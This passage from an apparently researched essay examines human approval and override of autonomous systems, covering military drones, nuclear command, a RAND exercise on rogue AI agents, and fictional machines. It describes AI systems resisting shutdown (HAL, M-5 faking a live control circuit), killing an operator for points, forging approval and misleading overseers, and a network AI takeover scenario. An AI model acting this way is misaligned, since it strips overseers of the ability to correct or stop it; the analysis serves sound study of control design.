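IMO plans to gather better evidence before it makes the code binding. In December 2026, its safety committee is due to consider the framework for an "experience-building phase". IIMS's *Landmark support for shipping innovation with publication of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* says this phase will last two years. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on a mandatory code will follow in 2028, with adoption expected by July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

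Counting accidents would reveal little in such a short trial. Suppose 20 ships take part for two years, and comparable crewed ships have one serious collision per 100 ship-years. A trial fleet three times as dangerous would have 1.2 collisions on average in its 40 ship-years, but would still have about a 30 per cent chance of having none. Da Luz argues that near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than routine voyages, and wants the trial to include lost links, transfers of command, competing alerts, software updates and rescues.

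Regulators could turn these into measurements:

- how long an incoming master takes to describe the nearby traffic correctly
- what share of override orders take effect before the ships are at their closest
- how often a ship that loses its link enters the right fallback state and keeps clear of traffic
- how long alerts wait when one event affects several ships
- whether a ship can recover a weighted dummy from the water in rough seas.

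Events like these happen often enough for regulators to estimate how often the fallback response fails. If each of the 20 ships lost contact near other traffic once a month, there would be 480 cases in two years. If the fallback response worked every time, regulators could be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 160 similar cases. The code requires companies to keep records for only 30 days, so they would have to submit them promptly or keep them longer to preserve evidence of near misses.

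## Weapons and military drones: the record of human approval in war

Bad weather may cut a merchant ship's command link, but an armed drone is more likely to lose its link to enemy jamming, and the same enemy may be shooting at the person whose approval the drone needs. Armed forces therefore have stronger reasons than shipping companies to let their machines act alone, and the best-known military rule on the subject allows them to do so.

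### What the US directive requires

The US Department of Defense's rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the January 2023 version the directive's first major update. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

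The directive does not say what level is appropriate. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), US diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. The directive does not require anyone to approve each strike, so a commander who studies the area and the weapon's test results before launching a weapon that finds its own targets may satisfy the rule.

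The directive neither bans nor permits any particular type of weapon, and only sets out which ones need extra scrutiny, as Lawfare explains. People have misread it in opposite ways. A former official whose office rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that campaigners imagined a secret stock of killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed that autonomous weapons were forbidden. In June 2026, a defence official claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive has no such rule, and if it did, it would prohibit the weapons it defines as autonomous. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon, but that is also true of a landmine.

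For the extra scrutiny, senior officials review a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review, though not the legal check, in cases of urgent military need. A weapon that receives a waiver must still allow for human judgement, but senior officials do not have to confirm that it does.

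It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The armed forces may have proposed nothing autonomous enough to need it, or the exemptions may have covered everything they wanted. Congress has since required waivers to be reported, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

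On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Some Democratic senators feared that the update would weaken human control. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was less worried, because the armed forces want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the human role into law.

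A Senate committee had by then approved a draft that would do so. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements that an inspector could check. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its attack, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The House version leaves much more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

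### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The directive later exempted supervised defensive weapons of this kind from senior review.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery tried to identify it by radio signal and got no reply, probably because of an electrical fault on the aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both airmen.

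A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, although Iraq could have had only a few of these types. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

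On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired at the radar and damaged it.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be false. A crew that had practised against simulated waves of enemy missiles would expect far fewer false alarms.

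The board wanted better identification of friendly aircraft and more operator control over the system. More control would have helped the Tornado only if the operators had also had a reason to doubt the computer. They already had to decide whether to launch after the alarm, and they approved the machine's mistake, as one would expect from experiments on automation bias.

### Drones that find their own targets in Ukraine

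In the Patriot cases a person was at least watching, but in 2026 reports emerged of an attack in Ukraine in which nobody chose the individual targets. According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut about two years before the reports and killed at least two Russian soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose firm made the drones, said that AI identified the targets in an area selected beforehand: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". *New Scientist* first reported the attack, and *Ars Technica* covered it in June 2026 as a one-time test.

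The details come largely from Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest in showing that the drones work. The retelling does not explain how anyone counted the dead, how the operators knew that no civilians were in the field, or whether they could have called the drones back. The claim that this was the first such killing is also uncertain. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that drones able to attack without a data link had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, but the panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while choosing their own targets.

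The second case is better documented but provides less evidence about how machines select targets. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to a person and steered itself with a commercial Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The deaths seem to have resulted from bad flying rather than a decision to attack them. A pilot watching live video might have pulled up or turned away, but someone who had only approved the tanks as a target could not have prevented the crash.

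Attacks by drones that strike independently still appear to be rare. Campaigners quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed forces have used such drones in select cases but have not deployed them widely.

### The case against approving every strike

The most practical military objection to a human in the loop is jamming. If an attack drone must wait for approval, an enemy that can cut its link can stop every attack without shooting anything down. The former Pentagon official in War on the Rocks cites the disruption of remotely piloted drones in Ukraine as a reason AI-enabled weapons have become necessary.

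A second difficulty is that one person may not have time to approve every strike. If 60 drones reach their targets within two minutes and each approval takes ten seconds, one person can approve only 12 of them, and approving all 60 would take five people. Defence leaves even less time. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the last 1,500 metres to a ship, roughly the reach of its close-in guns, in five seconds.

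The third argument is that an enemy may not show the same restraint. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that US policy must account for what adversaries are about to bring into battle. In his memorandum, Trump accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. But an enemy's lack of restraint matters only if restraint puts a military at a disadvantage, so this argument depends on the other two.

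Armies in Ukraine already fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam, although the cable limits their range and can snag. On other drones, the pilot picks the target and software follows it over the last stretch, after the link has gone, so a human still makes the decision, but a few seconds earlier.

Sending more drones can also make up for losses to jamming. Suppose the software picks a legitimate target 95 per cent of the time, and jamming cuts off 60 drones in 100, which then do not attack. The supervisor refuses 70 per cent of wrong targets and 5 per cent of legitimate ones, as in the earlier example of 1,000 proposals.

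| | Right targets hit | Wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 drones, no approval | 95 | 5 |
| 100 drones, approval for each strike | about 36 | 0.6 |
| 263 drones, approval for each strike | 95 | about 1.6 |

Requiring approval means this army uses 163 extra drones and prevents about 3.4 wrong strikes. At $500 a drone, each wrong strike prevented costs roughly $24,000, which is cheap if the victims would have been civilians or the army's own soldiers. The calculation leaves out pilots, who take longer to replace than drones, and it fails if jamming cuts every link. It also does not apply to a ship with five seconds left to defend itself, because its crew cannot compensate for a delay by firing later. The case against requiring approval for each strike is therefore much stronger for close-in defence than for attacks that can wait.

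### Approval in advance and judgement on the spot

The usual military compromise is pre-authorisation, as in Wesley and Poynton's example of a commander who releases a system for one hour. The US directive follows the same logic. A weapon should complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise break off or request further instructions.

Approval of this kind can go out of date before the drones arrive. Tan describes a brigade that sends a swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones get there, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a "specific target group", but it is unclear whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation. If they may, and an attack breaks the laws of war, it is also unclear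 whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

The approval quickly loses its meaning as time passes. A tank travelling at 30 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres after five minutes, an area of about 20 square kilometres. After 20 minutes it can be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Quadrupling the delay therefore multiplies by 16 both the area and the number of farms, ambulances and tractors in it that the commander has not looked at. A short time limit does more to preserve the human decision than a modest reduction in the area.

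Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, argues that someone on the spot has to decide. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), he recalls a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers.

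Ramos thinks a machine that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped, but he does not conclude that a machine should have made the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He argues that close combat on the ground requires an understanding of intent that software lacks, for example to tell whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

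Ramos's own error does not support that argument very well. He was there and had three sources that agreed, but he was still wrong, perhaps because all of them expected to see the enemy. He also gives no error rates for soldiers or machines, so nobody can say which would shoot fewer children. The episode is better evidence that approval helps establish who is responsible. Ramos told his commander at once that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. No drone can take responsibility, and it is much harder to say who should take it for the strikes at Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia.

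Moving the decision away from the battlefield does not solve the problem either if the person deciding has only the machine's information. Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran in 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds. Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data was old. The error may have had nothing to do with AI, but anyone who checked the same records before approving the strike would have seen the same wrong label.

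### What the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, calls for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but it does not ask for a person to approve every strike. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

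These limits resemble the ones that Wesley and Poynton put on their commander, so the two sides are closer than they sound, but they disagree about human targets. The ICRC could accept a system that attacks only tanks for an hour in an empty desert, if its behaviour was predictable, but it could not accept the drones at Bakhmut, however small the field, because they targeted soldiers.

Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the US directive "an inadequate response to the serious ethical, legal, accountability, and security concerns". It notes that the 2023 version did not radically change the original. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control or target people. It objects partly to the gap in accountability, since a machine cannot stand trial and a court may be unable to convict a commander who did not intend or foresee what the machine did.

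Supporters of the existing law reply that whoever launches a weapon is already responsible for taking precautions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz answers that international criminal law normally requires intent tied to a particular attack, whereas operators of a drone that flies out of contact choose a category of target and may never learn what it detected. The Senate draft would require records of what the software detected, which would help if they survived, but they will usually be destroyed if the drone explodes.

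### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, seven countries, led by Austria, Brazil and others, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

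Løvold (2026), who works for a group that favours a treaty, describes how the wording was weakened in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The original proposal was to "negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

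A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting this instrument, and states will then decide whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the meeting, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

Supporters of a treaty could avoid the veto by negotiating one elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would not bind countries that refused to join, and Russia and the United States have stayed out of both earlier treaties. It could still discourage companies and allies from involvement with the weapons, but it would probably do little to protect people in Zaporizhzhia.

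### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy under which AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented for a prominent US technology firm.

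Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly talking about different things. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon advisers, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that Anthropic's term "fully autonomous weapons" did not mean the same thing as the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems". They also doubt that large language models like Anthropic's would add much to such weapons at present, because software aboard a drone has to be narrow and testable. If they are right, the dispute probably kept few weapons from choosing their own targets, and it mattered because it was about who may set the limits.

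Under Trump's June memorandum, no company may have the ability to disable a military AI system, block its use or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly violate the policy, subject to temporary exceptions. There is a good argument for this rule, because a supplier that could switch off a weapon in battle would be as worrying as a bus manufacturer that could stop every bus in Oslo, and an intruder might gain the same power. But the rule also removes an outside check on what officers may do, and leaves the Pentagon as the main judge of how much human judgement is appropriate.

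### Nuclear launch

Governments are more willing to promise strict human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Russia has made no comparable public promise. The Senate draft would forbid using AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but not in choosing nuclear targets.

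The word "informing" may be the most valuable part of these promises. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov had no power to launch anything, so a rule that covered only the launch decision would have allowed a machine to replace him. A permissive action link would not have helped either, because a leader who believed a false warning could have released the correct codes.

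Nobody outside a government can currently check whether it keeps such a promise. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the general principle into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US research group, has urged every nuclear state to review its warning and command systems for ways an error or an intruder could start a war. States could publish the conclusions of these reviews without revealing the details, but rivals would have to take them on trust.

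A more specific promise would be easier to test. For example, states could promise that two people must confirm every warning using a sensor that does not feed the AI, or that no computer running AI is electrically connected to the launch circuit. An inspector could look for such a connection. Software would be much harder to check, because a state could replace it the day after the inspection, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival study its command system closely enough to detect the change.

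### Escape or withdrawal

No machine evaded a human veto in these wartime cases. The Patriots classified aircraft by criteria that people had written, and the Tornado's crew died after other people accepted the classification. At Bakhmut, people decided before the launch that no one would choose the individual targets. An enemy can cut a drone off from its supervisor by jamming, but engineers and commanders decide beforehand whether a drone that loses contact attacks, circles or comes home.

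In war, the requirement for human approval fails mainly because people withdraw it, never impose it, or keep it but don't give the supervisor enough time and information. Sometimes they are right to withdraw it, as when a ship has only five seconds to defend itself. The record is weak evidence that more capable machines would obey, because the software in these weapons is narrow and probably cannot plan around a veto. Armed forces might also not disclose that a weapon had disobeyed.

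Pressure to withdraw human approval is growing. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together and to start work by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo that Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Senate draft would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that autonomous weapons behave as expected against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

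## Machines that seize control: exercises, thought experiments and fiction

No machine in those wartime cases took control from people who were trying to keep it. Anyone preparing for that has to imagine it, as officials have recently begun to do in exercises and writers have done for decades.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times from spring 2025, with different people each time. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. It had 11 to 14 players, who took the roles of members of the US National Security Council's principals committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

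In the first half, players learn that somebody has hijacked driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the culprits turn out to be AI agents, programs that act by themselves, under nobody's control. They have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their motives.

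In every run, players wanted to shut down the systems that might be infected without shutting down everything else, but they thought the government's ability to do this was poor. The government would have to know which machines were in use and get their makers, some abroad, to cooperate at short notice. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, in case hijacked ones did not respond to a stop command. Factory engineers give the emergency stop its own circuit for a similar reason.

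Players in two of the runs raised concerns about security and civil rights. A hijacker or an oppressive government could also use a switch that officials can operate remotely, and the safe-shutdown receivers on RAND's list of robot policies have the same drawback. A switch that works only by hand avoids this problem, but someone has to walk up to a hijacked machine to press it.

Sending the order would be difficult too. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials could not rely on the usual channels. One alternative is to have machines stop unless someone regularly renews their permission to operate. But the agents could then stop every driverless ambulance by cutting the network, which might do more harm than the original attack.

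The players' other choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If the attacker was an AI that nobody controlled, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both, so players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and planning how to disable dangerous robots. The ability to stop selected machines is useful partly because officials can use it before they know who the attacker is.

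Four runs can show which problems occur to people in this situation, but not how a machine would behave, and they are only weak evidence of what a real committee would do. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of them took part in the same run. Another run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

RAND used nearly the same script each time, with small changes to sharpen the discussion. This makes the groups easier to compare, but the script may also explain why they agreed. In its first half, the government considers whether to shut down digital systems, so it is not surprising that every group discussed a shutdown. Even without that prompt, an idea that occurs to only half of all groups would come up in all four runs one time in 16. The script also had the agents spread regardless of what the players recommended in the first half, so the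 exercise could not test whether a shutdown would have contained them.

Smith and colleagues call their findings an initial view. They plan further runs in which players might, for example, be able to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether better information changes people's decisions, but only a test on real equipment could show whether the decisions work. The journalist Fred Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton about such a test from around 1997, in which a National Security Agency (NSA) team broke into the Defense Department's networks with commercially available equipment, forged emails and shut down fax lines. A comparable test for robots would be to ask several manufacturers to stop 1,000 machines each and to record how long they took and how many machines kept moving.

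### Colonel Hamilton's drone

A story about a drone that kills its own operator seemed at first to be a test result. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, warned a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London against relying too much on AI. He had worked on the F-16's automatic ground-collision system.

*Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) reported his example as a "simulated test". The drone's task was to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each one. It earned points for destroying sites. When the operator refused some of them, the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then deducted points for that, so it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

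The story spread widely online. On 2 June the society added a correction to its report. According to PolitiFact, the society said that Hamilton had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* quotes his clarification: "We've never run that experiment". Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone 'Attacked' Operator* reports that the air force said his remarks had been "taken out of context". The air force's explanation is less convincing than Hamilton's, because Robinson and Bridgewater quote him as saying "We were training it in simulation".

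The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done, and its argument has to be judged, like a formal model, by its assumptions. The argument requires that the drone can attack its own side and that it earns points for destroying a site even if the operator has refused permission. It also requires, though this is easy to miss, that the drone is free to fire when it receives no message from the operator.

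Suppose there are ten sites worth one point each, and the operator would refuse three of them. The trainers later deduct five points for killing the operator.

| The drone's choice | Points if it may fire unless refused | Points if it may fire only when approved |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the operator | 7 | 7 |
| Kill the operator | 10, or 5 after the deduction | 0, or −5 after the deduction |
| Destroy the tower | 10 | 0 |

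A drone that may fire unless someone objects gains three points by silencing the operator. If it loses points for doing so, it does better to destroy the communications tower instead. Soares and colleagues rejected penalties for interfering with a shutdown button because of this kind of loophole. A drone that needs approval for each strike gains nothing from either attack. Hamilton's story therefore makes sense only if the drone may fire unless the operator objects, although he described an operator who said yes to targets, which suggests that approval was required.

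Requiring approval does not remove the conflict between the drone and its operator. A drone that could forge the operator's "yes" would still earn ten points, so it must not be able to tamper with the permission check. It could also earn ten by presenting doubtful targets to the operator as certain. If only approved strikes counted towards the score, the drone would still gain by misleading the operator, and it would still gain by forging approval unless the scorer could detect the forgery.

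A drone also wouldn't necessarily discover these tactics in training. A drone that learned by trial and error in a simulator could learn to attack the tower only if a programmer had put a tower in the simulation and let the drone destroy it. A system that can plan from general knowledge might not need to practise the attack first. Hamilton's example doesn't show how likely either kind of system is to turn on its operator.

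### When the machine refuses the order

Stories about machines that seize control usually explain why the people in charge could not stop them. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the reason is that the machine controls the doors. The computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. After it reports a fault that nobody can find, the astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole discuss disconnecting it. HAL finds out and kills Poole and three hibernating crew members. Bowman, outside in a pod, orders HAL to open the doors, and it refuses. In the dialogue quoted in Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?*, HAL tells him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise.

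Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock that he can operate by hand, then removes HAL's memory modules. He regains command because the ship's designers left an entrance and the room that holds the computer's memory outside its control. He barely succeeds, since he has to cross a vacuum without a helmet.

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020), an essay from the 1990s that MIT Press has republished, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether HAL could be guilty of a crime. He explains that the law requires a guilty state of mind, such as a purpose or a belief, but not emotion. He argues that moral responsibility also requires a mind that can reflect on its own beliefs and desires. The chess computer Deep Blue could not do this, but HAL seems able to, since it remarks on suspicions that it cannot put aside.

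Dennett then considers HAL's possible excuses. One is something like an emotional breakdown, perhaps brought on by the stresses of the mission. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL has to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew, and the conflict "between truth, and concealment of truth" slowly damages it. HAL also has orders to continue the mission alone in an extreme emergency, so it disobeys Bowman partly because it is obeying someone else. Its disobedience is closer to the behaviour that Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced to unclear instructions in language-model tests than to an urge to rebel.

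Another possible excuse is self-defence. Dennett would call Bowman's plan to disconnect HAL assault, not murder, because someone could put the modules back. He suggests that HAL's trainers may be at fault for not explaining this to it. Knowing that a shutdown is temporary could reassure a machine that cared only about its own survival, but not one that cared about finishing the mission, since even a temporary stop might ruin it. The second kind would need corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown.

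In the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), a switch meant to return a starship to manual control fails. A scientist named Daystrom connects his new computer, M-5, to the *Enterprise* and, according to TV Tropes, an online guide to storytelling devices, fits a cut-off switch to Captain Kirk's chair. M-5 does well in its first tests, then destroys an uncrewed freighter. Kirk tries the switch, but it doesn't work. M-5 protects itself with a force field, and a crewman dies trying to disconnect it. The engineers then work on a control circuit that M-5 has already bypassed, because M-5 keeps sending pulses through it to make it look live.

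During a war game, M-5 attacks the other ships with full-strength weapons. Kirk persuades M-5 that it has committed murder. As Trekipedia's *The Ultimate Computer* recounts, M-5 sentences itself to death by lowering the *Enterprise*'s shields, and the crew disconnect it. By then the other ships are moving in to destroy the *Enterprise*, but their commander sees that it is defenceless and calls them off.

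Kirk's switch works only if M-5 gives up control, whereas a factory stop button cuts power however the machine responds. The false signal in the circuit is a reason to check any test of a stop with an instrument that the machine cannot influence, such as a separate meter on the motor's power supply.

### When the machine obeys the wrong order

Commanders can also lose control of a machine because it follows an earlier order too strictly. In *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), an insane US general, Ripper, sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union under a plan meant to let a lower commander retaliate if an enemy has destroyed Washington. On receiving the order, the crews set their radios to reject any message that does not begin with a three-letter code. This blocks false orders from the enemy, but it also blocks orders from the president because only Ripper knows the code.

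Three letters give 17,576 possible codes (26³). Another general in the film estimates that sending them all would take two and a half days, or about 12 seconds each. The bombers are two hours from their targets, so the president has time to try about 600 codes, which gives him roughly a one in 30 chance of sending the right one. An officer works out the code from Ripper's scribbles, and the recall reaches every surviving bomber except one with a damaged radio. That aircraft drops a bomb, which sets off a Soviet device designed to trigger automatically, destroy all life on the surface and be impossible to switch off.

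An order with an expiry time would have ended the attack without a message, although the expiry time could not be very short for a force meant to retaliate after losing its headquarters. Ripper's superiors could also have split the recall code among several officers, so that any two could rebuild it. Making a recall easier to send than an attack order would be riskier, because an enemy who learned to forge a recall could cancel a genuine retaliation. It would be sensible for a delivery drone, because a false recall would only make a parcel late.

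In the animated film *WALL-E* (2008), a starship's autopilot disobeys the captain because of an order that is almost 700 years old. People had left a polluted Earth aboard the ship, expecting to return when plants could grow again. The head of the company that built the ship then gave up on the planet and secretly ordered the autopilot to take control and never go back. When a robot delivers a living plant, the captain orders the ship home, but the autopilot refuses. The captain has to fight his way to a switch on the autopilot that returns the ship to manual control.

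The autopilot follows its orders exactly, but the man who gave them died centuries ago. His directive is a pre-authorisation with no time limit, and no later commander can cancel it. The directive's secrecy makes the problem worse, because each captain believes he is in command until his orders conflict with it. A real ship could have the same problem on a smaller scale if its owner gave its navigation software a standing instruction that the current master had never seen. A simple remedy would be to show the master every order in force, with its author and expiry date.

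### When people give up the override

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the designers deliberately leave out a human override. The United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear weapons. Its creator, Charles Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain with its own power supply and defences, so that neither an enemy nor a frightened official can interfere. Colossus detects a similar Soviet machine and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. Technicians then try to replace the missiles' arming devices with fakes during routine maintenance, but Colossus detects the swap and detonates warheads in their silos.

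This design has some logic, because an override gives power to anyone who can seize it or threaten the person who holds it. That is why Boeing's patented anti-hijacking autopilot could not be switched off from inside the aircraft. But a machine without an override is safe only if it never needs correcting. HAL's makers consider it "incapable of error", but Dennett argues that a program that handles hard problems by taking shortcuts has to risk mistakes, so its makers can reasonably call it very reliable but not infallible.

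The film ends with Colossus in charge. In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), a sequel to the novel behind the film, people defeat the computer with help from Mars.

At the start of *WarGames* (1983), many US missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys during a surprise drill. Their superiors see this as a defect, remove the officers from the silos and give control to a computer called WOPR, which constantly simulates nuclear wars. A teenage hacker starts one of these simulations, thinking he has reached a games company's computer. WOPR cannot distinguish the simulation from a real war and feeds commanders false reports of a Soviet attack.

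The commanders nearly retaliate, but the hacker and WOPR's designer persuade them to wait until real explosions confirm the attack. The bases that should have been hit report that they are unharmed. WOPR then tries to launch the missiles by itself. Nobody dares disconnect it, because the silos are set to fire if it goes silent, as they would if the enemy had destroyed headquarters. The hacker and the designer finally set it to play noughts and crosses against itself. After a long series of draws, it simulates its plans for nuclear war, finds that none of them produces a winner either, and stops.

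The officers' refusals were a safeguard as well as a weakness. An officer who will not fire on a false alarm may not fire on a real one either, so an organisation that counts only failures to launch will see no reason to keep such people. The film came out less than four months before Stanislav Petrov doubted a real-life alarm that turned out to be false. The silos have the same flaw as Hamilton's drone, since in both designs the machine may fire when it receives no signal.

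The film's code-breaking is much less realistic. WOPR finds a launch code of ten letters and digits one character at a time. If a lock confirmed each character separately, a computer would need at most 360 guesses (36 × 10). If the lock accepted or rejected only the whole code, the computer would face about 3.7 quadrillion possibilities (36¹⁰) and, at a million guesses a second, would take about 58 years on average to find the right one.

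In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, four computers called the Machines advise each region of the world on how to run its economy. People have grown used to following the advice, although no Machine refuses an order and nobody removes an override. Stephen Byerley, the world's chief coordinator, notices small errors that no Machine should make, which have harmed companies and officials linked to a movement that opposes the Machines. He suspects the movement's members of ignoring the advice in order to discredit the computers, and wants to suppress the movement.

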